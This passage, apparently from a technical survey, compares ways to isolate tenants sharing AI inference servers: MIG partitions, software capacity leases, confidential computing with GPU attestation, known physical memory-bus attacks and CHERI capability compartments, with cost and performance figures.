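NVIDIA says that when an application in one MIG instance fails, applications in the others continue. This is the clearest advantage over MPS. Hardware faults are more complicated because some affect parts the whole chip depends on.

GPU memory uses error-correcting codes to detect and repair flipped bits. If an error is too large to repair, the driver tries to stop the bad data from spreading. If it succeeds, NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* page calls the error "contained". The driver then ends the affected application and marks the faulty memory page as unusable, while the other applications keep running. If containment fails, the whole GPU needs a reset. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* guide gives the procedure for this and other hardware faults.

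| Fault on a GPU with MIG | Work that stops | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Application failure in one instance | That application | Restart the application |
| Contained memory error | The affected application | Restart it; the driver avoids the faulty page |
| Uncontained memory error | All instances on the GPU | Let the other instances finish their work, then reset the GPU |
| Failed write involving the power-management unit | All instances on the GPU | Reset the GPU and report the fault |

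MIG still lets the other tenants finish their work after an uncontained memory error, and then only the faulty GPU needs a reset. Without MIG, NVIDIA tells operators to reboot the whole machine immediately. The MIG procedure seems to assume that the bad data have not crossed into another instance.

Operators also need to know which tenant a fault belongs to. The *GPU health checking* page in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used container manager, shows an error recorded against a single MIG instance rather than the whole GPU. An operator can then stop sending work to that instance and keep using the others.

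### A deployment between departments

Pegatron, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer where Peng and colleagues work, runs AI models for its own software developers. Several departments share the company's GPU cluster, and their source code and prompts may be in the same GPU memory and host logs. Pegatron separates the departments with MIG partitions and container namespaces. It also restricts network traffic, uses encrypted connections in which both sides prove their identity, and gives individual developers their own access tokens.

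The partitions do not cover Pegatron's main coding model, GLM-5.2, which has about 465 GB of weights even after compression and runs across four B200 GPUs. It needs whole GPUs with fast links between them, and NVIDIA tells users of its GB300 workstation to turn MIG off when they need those links. Developers from different departments who use the model therefore share its servers, which may reuse cached prompt text across requests. Pegatron relies on the network and access controls to separate these developers. The paper is mainly a cost study and describes the partitions without testing them.

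Its cost figures show why companies want to share. Reserving the four GPUs for one developer for 28 days would cost $10,752, while 160 billed hours on the shared cluster cost $2,560. With operating costs and the time spent repairing the model's mistakes included, sharing cost 40% less than a commercial API, and reserving the GPUs would have cost 44% more. These figures come from a single developer, and the 160 hours are a billing convention rather than measured use. The saving comes from sharing a large model server over time, which does not require MIG.

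### Can software do the same job?

Partitions can make generation much less efficient when tenants use the same model. Aun and colleagues explain that each decoding step reads the model's weights once, however many sequences are in the batch, while each sequence also has to read its own cached results. If W is the size of the weights, n the number of sequences and K the cached data for one sequence, then

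**memory read per token = W/n + K**

Suppose 28 users share a model with 8 GB of weights, and each has 0.25 GB of cached results. One server on an undivided GPU reads 8/28 + 0.25, or 0.54 GB per token. If the GPU is divided into seven MIG instances with four users each, it reads 8/4 + 0.25, or 2.25 GB per token, because every instance has to read its own copy of the weights. The instances also use only seven of the eight memory slices. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the divided GPU therefore produces about a fifth as many tokens per second. The effect is large in practice too. For a real model with 8 billion parameters, Aun and colleagues calculate that an output token costs 22.5 times less in a batch of 70 than on its own.

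The proposed alternative is a "capacity lease" that the scheduler enforces in software. The lease guarantees a tenant a minimum share of each processing step, reserves blocks of KV cache and keeps the tenant's model loaded. The operator publishes a contention ratio, which is the total throughput promised to tenants divided by the throughput the hardware can sustain.

Tests of this on three RTX 5000 Ada GPUs set a limit of 50 milliseconds per output token. When tenants used all they had been promised, the guaranteed class always met the limit at a ratio of promised to actual capacity of 0.31:1. It met the limit 82% of the time at 0.43:1 and never from 0.57:1 upward. Larger batches produce more tokens overall but make each step slower. Software can therefore guarantee throughput without partitions, but if the contract also promises low latency, the operator can guarantee less than half of the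 capacity. In a simulation, the operator could promise 5.5 times the capacity as long as tenants did not use their leases, much as broadband companies oversell their lines.

St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft report a related result from production. They sent short, medium and long prompts to separate groups of servers, so that long requests no longer held up short ones. This roughly halved the number of GPUs needed. The average batch was 14 times as large for short prompts as for long ones.

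Partitions make the most economic sense when tenants run different small models, because their requests could not share a batch anyway. When many tenants use the same popular model, batching their requests together is usually far cheaper, but the hardware then does not separate the tenants.

### Performance isolation and security isolation

St. Amant and colleagues call their method "isolation", but they mean performance isolation, which stops one workload from slowing another. Security isolation stops a tenant, even a hostile one, from reading or changing another's data or deliberately shutting down its work. Neither grouping prompts by length nor leasing capacity provides security isolation, and grouping can put different tenants' requests in the same batch. A scheduler that always meets its latency targets can still run all its tenants in one process, where a memory bug could expose everyone's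 prompts.

In its ordinary mode, MPS protects memory but not performance or availability. An option on some Blackwell GPUs divides one GPU into several devices under MPS. NVIDIA says the option, unlike MIG, does not enforce strict isolation of memory or performance, though the two may look alike to an operator.

MIG aims to isolate both tenants' performance and their data with the same hardware. Separate cache banks keep performance steady and also remove one place where a tenant could observe a neighbour's activity. But steady throughput in a test is not evidence that secrets are safe, because a leak through another shared part may not visibly affect speed. AWS's claim that a workload on one instance "cannot affect a workload on another" is too strong even for availability, since NVIDIA's recovery procedure resets every instance on the GPU after an uncontained memory error.

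## The case for encrypted, attested environments

In the designs described so far, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. An attacker who takes over the host, or a dishonest administrator, can therefore read every tenant's prompts and weights. Supporters of confidential computing argue that the hypervisor does not need this access, because it can start virtual machines, schedule them and allocate their memory without reading what the memory contains. If the hardware encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never holds, an attacker who controls the host can read only ciphertext.

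The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, argued to the UK government in February that ordinary cloud security keeps outsiders away but often leaves weights within reach of the provider's hypervisor and administrators. Contracts and certifications do not prove what happens on the machine. The consortium recommends treating the infrastructure as untrusted and releasing decryption keys only after the hardware has shown which software is running.

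The illustrative server gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose each of the eight tenants has a whole accelerator, and h is again the yearly probability that an attacker takes over the hypervisor. Let e be the probability that such an attacker can also break the encryption around the virtual machines. Then

**expected loss from disclosure = 4p + q + 8 × h × e**

**expected loss of service = 4p + q + 8h**

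With invented figures of 1% each for p, q and h and 10% for e, the loss from disclosure falls from 0.13 to 0.058 tenants a year. The loss of service stays at 0.13, because whoever controls the host can still switch everything off.

### Users, model owners and service providers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties. The user, or data owner, wants to keep prompts and outputs secret from the other two. The model owner wants the same secrecy for the weights and architecture. The service provider runs the machines and wants to assure both that it can't see any of this information. For example, a hospital might send patient records to a model that an AI company runs on rented cloud servers.

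Computing on encrypted data is still too slow for large models, so the proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, whose memory the host's software cannot read.

Protecting prompts and protecting weights are separate choices. If the provider's front end decrypts each prompt before passing it to the protected environment, the weights may be safe but the provider can read the prompts. To keep prompts private as well, the user's software has to encrypt them so that only the protected environment can decrypt them.

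### How a CPU protects a virtual machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version. A small security processor on the CPU chip generates a key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data on its way to main memory and decrypts it on the way back. Software on the main processor cores cannot read the key, whatever its privileges. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its registers.

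Encryption alone does not stop a hostile hypervisor from rearranging memory. The hypervisor controls the page tables that map a guest's addresses to physical memory, so it could swap two encrypted pages or restore an old copy of one. A guest might then use a list of permitted users that it had replaced the day before. SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which records each physical page's owner and where the page belongs in the owner's memory. The hardware checks the table on relevant accesses and raises a fault if the hypervisor has tampered with a page. Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA take the same general approach with different firmware interfaces.

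### From start-up to the first answer

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how to start a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. With the key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the full sequence on an AMD server is as follows:

1. The operator puts the GPU into confidential mode, and the GPU boots only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host creates the virtual machine, and the security processor generates its memory key.
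2. The security processor measures the virtual machine by computing a hash of its initial contents. Changing a single byte would produce a different hash.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared key. They use it to encrypt what they send each other over the PCI Express (PCIe) link.
4. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement, and the GPU signs a report about its own hardware and firmware. Both signatures trace back to secrets that the manufacturers fused into the chips. A verifier checks them and compares the measurements with approved values.
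5. The virtual machine sends the model owner's key server its signed report, which includes a temporary public key. If the report is acceptable, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key, so only this virtual machine can use the reply.
6. The user's software checks a report in the same way and encrypts the prompt for the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and the prompt, sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link and returns an encrypted answer.

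When the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPU and destroys the temporary keys. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests.

### What attestation does not settle

A valid attestation report identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will accurately measure an image with a backdoor. Someone has to read the source code, then confirm that the program in the report came from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without them, the party that builds the program could add a function that leaks the other parties' data.

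Approved versions also have to expire. If researchers find a flaw in a model server and the key server still accepts its old measurement, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation, exploit the flaw and take the weights.

The location of the key server matters just as much. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could exploit it. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's policy to allow a new user, and decrypt the weights without ever entering the protected environment. Running a key server on the model owner's machines avoids this but requires considerable engineering, as does running one inside a protected environment.

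### Why data went through bounce buffers

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs. CPUs at the time could protect a virtual machine's memory but could not give devices access to it, so they blocked all devices from the private pages. The GPU could use DMA only on shared pages, which the host could also read.

NVIDIA therefore used shared pages as a staging area, called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts data inside the virtual machine and copies the result to the buffer. The GPU's DMA engine fetches and decrypts it, then places it in the GPU's protected memory. Results return the same way. The buffer has no hardware protection, but it holds only ciphertext. Each message also carries a tag that reveals tampering, and both ends count messages. If the host resends message 57 in place of message 58, decryption fails.

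Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how confidential computing affects GPU performance in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. In one comparison, copies to a B200 GPU ran at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those rates, loading 50 GB of weights takes about 14 seconds instead of one. That delay is tolerable for a server that loads a model once and runs it for days, but the slower copying is a much bigger problem for one that keeps moving weights or cached results between the host and the GPU.

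Bounce buffers also prevent a network card from exchanging data directly with GPU memory. Some operators process prompts on one machine and generate output on another, so they have to send the KV cache from the first to the second. In confidential mode, the cache has to pass through both hosts' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay this adds.

### Letting an attested device use protected memory

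Trusted device assignment avoids the extra copy by bringing the GPU inside the protected environment. The industry standard for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). AMD's implementation is SEV-TIO, Intel's is TDX Connect, and Arm is adding support to CCA.

The TEE security manager authenticates the device and installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link. On AMD machines it is firmware on a separate processor, and on Intel and Arm machines it is software in a protected CPU mode. Williams (2025) explains in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* that the host's copy of Linux should not do this job because the virtual machine later needs reliable information about whether the device is genuine, and it has no reason to trust the host.

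The device's settings are then locked, and the virtual machine checks the evidence about the device before accepting the device. In the Arm design that K.V (2026) submitted to Linux in *coco/TSM*, the device can use DMA only after attestation succeeds. It can then read and write private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the traffic on the link. An IOMMU still restricts the device to the right virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that under TDX Connect, Intel's trusted module manages the IOMMU's address translations.

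The drawback of trusted assignment is a larger trusted computing base. With bounce buffers, a compromised GPU can misuse the data that the tenant sends it but cannot read the rest of the virtual machine's private memory. Trusted assignment may let it read that memory. *CAPIO* (2025) adds that SEV-TIO assigns a device to a whole virtual machine, not to a single program inside it.

Hardware support is ahead of software support. Intel says that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, and NVIDIA's white paper lists TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers. But Linux developers are adding support in stages. In December 2025, Williams asked for link encryption on AMD machines to be included in Linux 6.19 and left the full process for later. In February 2026, patches from Kardashevskiy (2026) in *PCI/TSM* let a guest lock and accept a device but left enabling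 DMA to private memory for a later phase. Intel's March patches, from Xu (2026) in *PCI/TSM*, covered only link encryption. In October 2026, *CVM-Store* (2026) still described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

### Products and overheads in 2026

Operators can already buy GPUs with confidential computing, though most of those in use depend on bounce buffers. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

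| NVIDIA product | GPUs in one protected environment | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight-GPU systems | 8 | Bounce buffers | Not encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | Bounce buffers | None |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Bounce buffers, with TDISP to follow | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

The Hopper and Blackwell modes in NVIDIA's white paper all assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine. A tenant who needs only a seventh of a GPU must therefore pay for all of it or share a protected environment with others.

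Asad and Grunseid compared the same server with confidential mode on and off, using eight B200s and Intel TDX. They took the security guarantee as given and measured only its price:

| Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified SGLang model server | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched SGLang | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, 2,048-token outputs | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, 2,048-token outputs | About 3% |
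| Eight GPUs, 256-token outputs | 14% |

The large losses on one GPU come mainly from software. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode that copy blocks, so the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes nearly all the loss.

Every command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. The extra time in each step is therefore roughly

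**extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds**

In a test with vLLM, each step involved about 185 commands, which added 2.2 milliseconds of delay. The step grew from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Larger batches spread the delay over more tokens. Bundling many commands into one, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, removes most of the delay.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Most of this overhead occurs while the model processes the prompt, so it slows short answers proportionally more than long ones.

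NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its own results for eight-GPU B300 systems, losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9% over 14 settings, only two of which reached 98%. The penalty is still small for a well-configured server. At the previous section's price of $4 an hour for a B200, a 3% loss adds 12 cents to the cost of an hour's normal output. A 35% loss would add $2.15, so operators should test their own model server before assuming the lower figure.

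### What a hostile host can still do

A hostile host can still cut off service, and neither AMD nor NVIDIA promises to prevent that. Tenants who need reliable service have to arrange it by other means, such as a second provider.

The host can also learn something from timing, because it schedules the virtual machine and decides when to deliver interrupts. On older AMD processors, it could also read the encrypted memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, so an attacker could see when a value changed or returned to an earlier one. Asad and colleagues say researchers used this in practical attacks. Newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor if the feature is on. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode to close a similar leak, but this also makes slow workloads harder to diagnose.

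Tenants who no longer trust the host have to trust the chip makers more. On AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the attestation keys and could then forge attestation reports. NVIDIA's implementation is also hard for outsiders to inspect, and Gu and colleagues list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* calls for a common format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. That would make the reports easier to check but would not reveal flaws in the firmware.

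### Attacks on the memory bus and the PCIe link

Physical access gives an attacker more options. Asad and colleagues name three demonstrations: BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. BadRAM, from December 2024, altered the chip that reports a memory module's size to the computer. Two addresses then led to the same memory, and an attacker could use one to get around the protection on the other. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and reports the result during attestation.

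Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published in autumn 2025, gets past that check. It uses a circuit board, built for about $50, that sits between the CPU and a DDR4 memory module. The board behaves normally during start-up and creates duplicate addresses only afterwards.

TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on newer DDR5 memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix recorded traffic on the memory bus with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor did not help, because they read it from the wires. They recovered secret keys, including Intel attestation keys, by looking for repeated ciphertext. An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine pass attestation, and the model owner's key server will then send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers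 also showed that this undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the CPU's environment being genuine.

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside their threat models, and AMD said it did not plan a mitigation for TEE.fail. NVIDIA had set a more ambitious goal in its white paper, to stop devices on the PCIe and memory buses from leaking data, and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. A $50 circuit board does not seem sophisticated, although installing one still requires access to the server.

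In December 2025 PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in the link encryption that TDISP depends on. Under some conditions, a receiver could accept old or wrongly ordered data as valid. The severity scores were low because an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link. PCI-SIG corrected the specification, and Intel and AMD listed affected server processors and pointed customers to firmware updates. These flaws are easier to fix than those behind the memory attacks, which exploit the way the processors encrypt memory.

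All this weakens the claim that tenants need not trust the operator. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too, so SEV-SNP's threat model treats the same company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor and trusted when it controls the building. In the formula above, e may be small for a remote attacker who has taken over the host, but it could be close to 1 for an operator willing to attach a device to the memory bus. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing for the weights of dangerous models, but the report also requires protection against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's stated threat models do not meet that requirement.

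### Tenants inside the same environment

Encryption separates a protected environment from the host, but it does not separate the programs inside from one another. The virtual machine contains an operating system, the GPU driver, a model server and many libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any of them, including the Linux kernel and libraries such as PyTorch, endangers the whole environment. A malformed prompt that exploits a bug in the model server arrives through the encrypted channel like any other prompt.

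Suppose all eight tenants on the illustrative server use the same popular model. Batching their requests saves money, so the operator runs a single model server in one protected environment. The host can no longer read anyone's prompts, but a tenant who takes control of the shared process can read the other seven's data. Attestation would still succeed, because the server is exactly the program that everyone approved.

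Separate environments would contain the attack, but each tenant would need a whole GPU and tenants could no longer share batches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest removing unnecessary software and restricting which outside services the environment can contact. These measures leave an attacker fewer bugs to exploit and fewer ways to send data out, but they do not put a barrier between the code that reads a prompt and the code that holds the weights.

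## The case for fine-grained compartments built on capabilities

The designs described so far put one boundary around a whole virtual machine, a slice of a chip or an encrypted environment. Supporters of fine-grained compartments argue that this gives the code inside the boundary too much authority. A tokenizer, the library that turns text into tokens, needs access only to one request, a vocabulary table and somewhere to write its result. A driver needs only some of its device's registers and a few buffers. On this view, each parser, library and driver should hold pointers only to the memory it needs and be unable to create pointers to anything else.

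Operators can already put components in separate processes, containers or virtual machines. *CAP-VMs* (Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works badly when the components exchange a lot of data. Ordinary processors control access to memory in whole pages, and only the kernel or hypervisor can change the page tables. Separated components must therefore either copy their data or have the kernel or hypervisor remap pages, and both are slow. Sartakov and colleagues wanted hardware that could grant access to any range of bytes without changing the page tables.

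### Bounds, permissions and the validity tag

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is the best-developed hardware of this kind. It extends a processor's instruction set so that programs use capabilities instead of plain addresses. Arm, Microsoft and Codasip have each implemented it. A later section covers whether a server operator can buy a CHERI processor.

*Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, by Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, describes the version for 64-bit machines. A capability is 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer. Half of it holds the address, and the other half holds the permissions and a compressed form of the bounds, which are the lowest and highest addresses the pointer may reach. Whenever a program uses the capability, the processor checks that the address lies within the bounds and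 that the permissions allow the operation, such as reading, writing or executing code. If either check fails, the processor raises an exception and blocks the access.

A program could defeat these checks if it could write its own bounds. CHERI prevents this with a validity tag, one extra bit for every 128 bits of memory, which programs cannot set directly. If a program changes any part of a capability with an ordinary write, the hardware clears the tag and the processor no longer accepts those bits as a pointer. A program can get a new capability only by deriving it from an existing one, and the new one can never have wider bounds or more permissions. At start-up the operating system holds a capability to all of memory, and every other capability is derived from that one.

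Capabilities reduce what an attacker gains by taking over a component. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) explains that code can reach only the memory that the capabilities in its registers lead to, either directly or through further capabilities stored in that memory. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is also a capability, so the same rule limits which code a component can execute.

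### A tokenizer that can reach one request

Suppose a front end stores incoming requests side by side in a 4 KB page that starts at address 0x8000. Tenant A's request is 512 bytes long and occupies 0x8000 to 0x81ff. Tenant B's request begins at 0x8200. The front end has a read-write capability to the whole page.

Before calling the tokenizer, the front end copies this capability, narrows the copy to A's 512 bytes and removes its write permission. It then passes the tokenizer this copy, a read-only capability to the vocabulary and a capability for writing tokens into an empty buffer.

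Now suppose A's request is malicious. It gives its own length as 700 bytes, and a bug makes the tokenizer trust that number. On an ordinary processor, the tokenizer would read 188 bytes of B's prompt and might return them to A. With CHERI, the processor stops it at 0x8200. The limit also holds if the attacker gains full control of the tokenizer:

| The tokenizer's attempt | The hardware's response |
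|---|---|
| Read 0x81ff, the last byte of A's request | Allows it |
| Read 0x8200, the first byte of B's request | Raises an exception: out of bounds |
| Overwrite A's request | Raises an exception: no permission to write |
| Widen the bounds to 1,024 bytes | Produces no valid capability |
| Use the number 0x8200 as a pointer | Raises an exception: no tag |

Page tables could not have separated these two requests, because both are in the same page.

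The protection depends on the front end passing only the capabilities it intends to. If A's buffer also contained a capability to the next request in a queue, the tokenizer could follow it to B's prompt, and the hardware would allow the access. The front end must also clear its own capabilities from the registers before the tokenizer starts. For the call itself, CHERI has sealed capabilities, which a program can hold and pass on but cannot change or use to read memory. Sartakov and colleagues describe a call instruction that accepts only a matching pair of them, one for the code to run and one for its data. A caller can then enter a compartment only at its designated entry points.

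How much this helps depends on how much of the risky code handles one request at a time. The previous section ended with a shared model server that eight tenants use through a single process. Let p be the yearly probability that an attacker compromises this process, and let f be the share of those attacks that begin in code such as the tokenizer, which needs only one tenant's request. Let c be the probability that the compartments themselves fail, for example because of a bug in the code that switches between them. Then

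**expected loss = p × (f × 1 + (1 − f) × 8) + 8c**

Without compartments, the loss is 8p, or 0.08 tenants a year if p is 1%. With compartments, it is 0.045 + 8c if f is 50%, which is an improvement as long as c is below about 0.44%. If f is 90%, the loss is 0.017 + 8c. These figures are invented, but they show that compartments help less when more attacks begin in the scheduler or the worker, because those attacks still expose all eight tenants.

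### Compartments for unmodified programs

Cloud providers have little control over their tenants' code, so Sartakov and colleagues wanted to isolate programs that weren't written to use capabilities. CHERI's hybrid mode makes this possible. The processor holds one default capability for data and another for code, and it checks every ordinary instruction against them. A program whose default capabilities cover a 1 GB region can use plain pointers anywhere in that region but cannot access memory outside it.

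Several such programs can share one address space, each in its own region. A small trusted program, the Intravisor, starts them and provides controlled ways to exchange data and call each other's functions. On prototype hardware, using these instead of ordinary network sockets reduced the latency of Redis, an in-memory database, by up to 54%. Putting a Python service's cryptography in a separate compartment slowed the service by up to 12%. The host's kernel remains in the trusted computing base, and a bug in one region can still corrupt anything else in that region.

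CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI machines, has a similar feature called co-located processes. These are ordinary Unix processes except that they share an address space, and each begins with capabilities only to its own memory. One process can give another access to a buffer by sending it a capability over a socket. Metzger and colleagues timed 10,000 messages between two processes. The total time grew with message size when the processes copied the messages, but stayed at about 40 milliseconds for all sizes when they sent capabilities instead.

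### A GPU driver outside the kernel

In 2025, Metzger and colleagues used co-located processes to take rights away from a GPU driver. They point out that one GPU driver in the Linux kernel has more than three million lines of code. They cite Google's finding that four of the nine Android privilege-escalation flaws that attackers exploited in 2023 before a fix existed were in GPU drivers.

Making the kernel's pointers safe does not solve this problem. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, adds two lines to the driver. When a chosen program calls the driver with certain parameters, those lines set the program's user ID to zero, which makes it an administrator. The driver needs no forged pointer, because kernel code that serves a call can already reach the caller's identity record. Preventing this requires removing the driver's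 access to such records, most simply by moving the driver out of the kernel.

The researchers did this on Arm's Morello, a prototype server processor with CHERI and a Mali G76 GPU. They moved Panfrost, the open-source driver for Mali GPUs, into its own process, where it sets up the GPU, creates buffers and submits work. Small sandboxed programs in the kernel handle the urgent part of each interrupt, because waking a process would take too long.

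A small kernel component takes over management of the GPU's page tables from the driver, and it maps only memory that the kernel has allocated for GPU buffers. If the driver still controlled the page tables, an attacker who compromised it could map another process's memory for the GPU and run a GPU program to copy the contents out. Metzger and colleagues propose that GPU makers write the kernel component and that operating-system vendors check and ship it.

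The driver could still get around this component by changing the GPU registers that set the location of the page tables. CPU programs access the GPU's registers through memory addresses, so the kernel gives the driver a capability that covers most of the registers but ends before the ones for the page tables. Ordinary page protection could do the same only where the safe and unsafe registers are on different pages.

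The table shows how much longer programs took than with the original driver in the kernel:

| Location of the driver | Compute, mean | Compute, maximum | Graphics, mean | Graphics, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 7.9% | 48.2% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| CHERI compartment | 6% | 36.6% | 5% | 11.2% |

The spread comes mainly from how often a program calls the driver:

**extra time ≈ number of GPU jobs × extra time per submission**

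A program that submits many short jobs and waits for each one incurs the full overhead. Preparing the next job while the GPU is busy can hide most of it. When the driver ran in an ordinary process, two of the 14 compute benchmarks lost more than 20% of their performance, and the others lost less than 9%.

Text generation also involves many short jobs, so a delay on each one could slow a language model. The Mali GPU in the study has no scheduler in its firmware, so each job made an additional round trip through the kernel. Programs on NVIDIA GPUs submit their work without the kernel-mode driver, so moving that driver out of the kernel should not delay each submission, though it would slow memory mapping. The overhead on a data-centre GPU could therefore be lower, but the study did not test one.

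Most of the security benefit here does not require CHERI, because the ordinary process also keeps the driver out of the kernel. On average, the ordinary process was only about two percentage points slower on compute benchmarks. CHERI adds finer control over the registers and catches many memory bugs inside the driver.

The trusted computing base did not shrink either. Panfrost had 3,209 lines of code in the kernel, while the shared framework, the interpreter for the interrupt programs and the page-table component add 4,511. Only the 822 lines for page tables are specific to this GPU, so the tradeoff would be much better for a driver with millions of lines.

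Metzger and colleagues aimed to stop attackers from gaining the kernel's privileges. A compromised driver would still handle every client's buffers and jobs, so it could probably disrupt all of them and perhaps read their data. On the illustrative server, the host would be safer, but a compromised driver might still affect all eight tenants. Running several copies of the driver could limit the damage, but the study leaves that to future work.

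### A checker between the accelerator and memory

Capabilities on the CPU do not restrict an accelerator that does not support them. Without other protection, the accelerator can use DMA to read a neighbour's buffer or replace a capability in main memory with one that has wider bounds. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hardware unit called the CapChecker, which sits between unmodified accelerators and main memory.

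When a task starts, the CPU sends the CapChecker a capability for each buffer the task may use. A task that multiplies matrix A by matrix B and stores the result in C needs three capabilities. The CapChecker keeps them in a table that the accelerator cannot reach. For each memory request, it identifies the task and the buffer, looks up the capability, and forwards the request only if the bounds and permissions allow it. It also clears the validity tag on anything the accelerator writes, so the accelerator cannot forge capabilities that the CPU would accept.

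The precision of the check depends on the accelerator's wiring. If buffers A, B and C each have their own memory port, the CapChecker can identify which buffer a request should use and will catch an overflow from A into B. If all requests come through one port, the driver puts a buffer number in the top 8 bits of each address. A faulty or hostile task could alter those bits and reach the wrong buffer among its own, but it could not reach another task's buffers.

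The table needs one entry per buffer, whatever the buffer's size. One matrix benchmark uses 24 buffers of 16 KB, so it needs 24 entries. An IOMMU with 4 KB pages would need 96 and could not separate two buffers in the same page.

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea with 19 small accelerator benchmarks in a hardware simulation. The CapChecker slowed the benchmarks by 1.4% on average and enlarged the circuit by about 15%. Most slowed by less than 5%, but one very short benchmark took 30% longer, going from 3,863 to 5,020 clock cycles. The researchers also found that inputs chosen to provoke memory errors, such as buffer overflows, did so in most of the benchmarks. One kind of error occurred when a user set a loop's length to more than the size of the array.

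These results do not carry over to most model servers. The paper excludes GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) because they manage memory while they run. It describes Cerebras's very large AI chips as a better fit because the CPU sets up their pointers. The paper also assumes the driver is trustworthy and ignores side channels. The CapChecker would not protect against a compromised driver, because the driver decides which capabilities go into the table.

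Naylor and colleagues explain why an external checker suits GPUs poorly. A checker outside the chip cannot determine which pointer an access came from, so it would have to permit any access that at least one capability in its table allows. For a batch with eight tenants' data, it would have to permit access to all eight tenants' buffers. It also cannot detect accesses to the fast memory inside the GPU.

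### Capabilities inside a GPU core

Naylor and colleagues instead built capabilities into the GPU core itself. The main obstacle was register storage. NVIDIA's GA100 chip supports up to 262,144 threads at once, and each thread has its own registers. On their 32-bit core, a capability adds 33 bits to every 32-bit register, which increases register storage by 103%. Earlier researchers had rejected CHERI for GPUs because of this overhead.

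The solution relies on GPUs running threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, usually on different elements of the same array. In that case, the threads' pointers have different addresses but the same bounds and permissions, so the hardware can store the shared part once for the whole group. This takes 33 bits and a little bookkeeping instead of 1,056 bits (32 × 33).

This reduced the storage overhead from 103% to 14%. None of the 14 benchmarks kept pointers in more than half of its registers, so the researchers forecast that the overhead would fall to 7% if a compiler reserved half the registers for ordinary numbers. Programs ran 1.6% slower on average and needed no changes to their source code. The core's logic grew by about 18%, slightly more than it would from adding a multiplier to each of its 32 lanes. The researchers expect a smaller percentage increase on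 a commercial GPU, whose cores contain much more logic.

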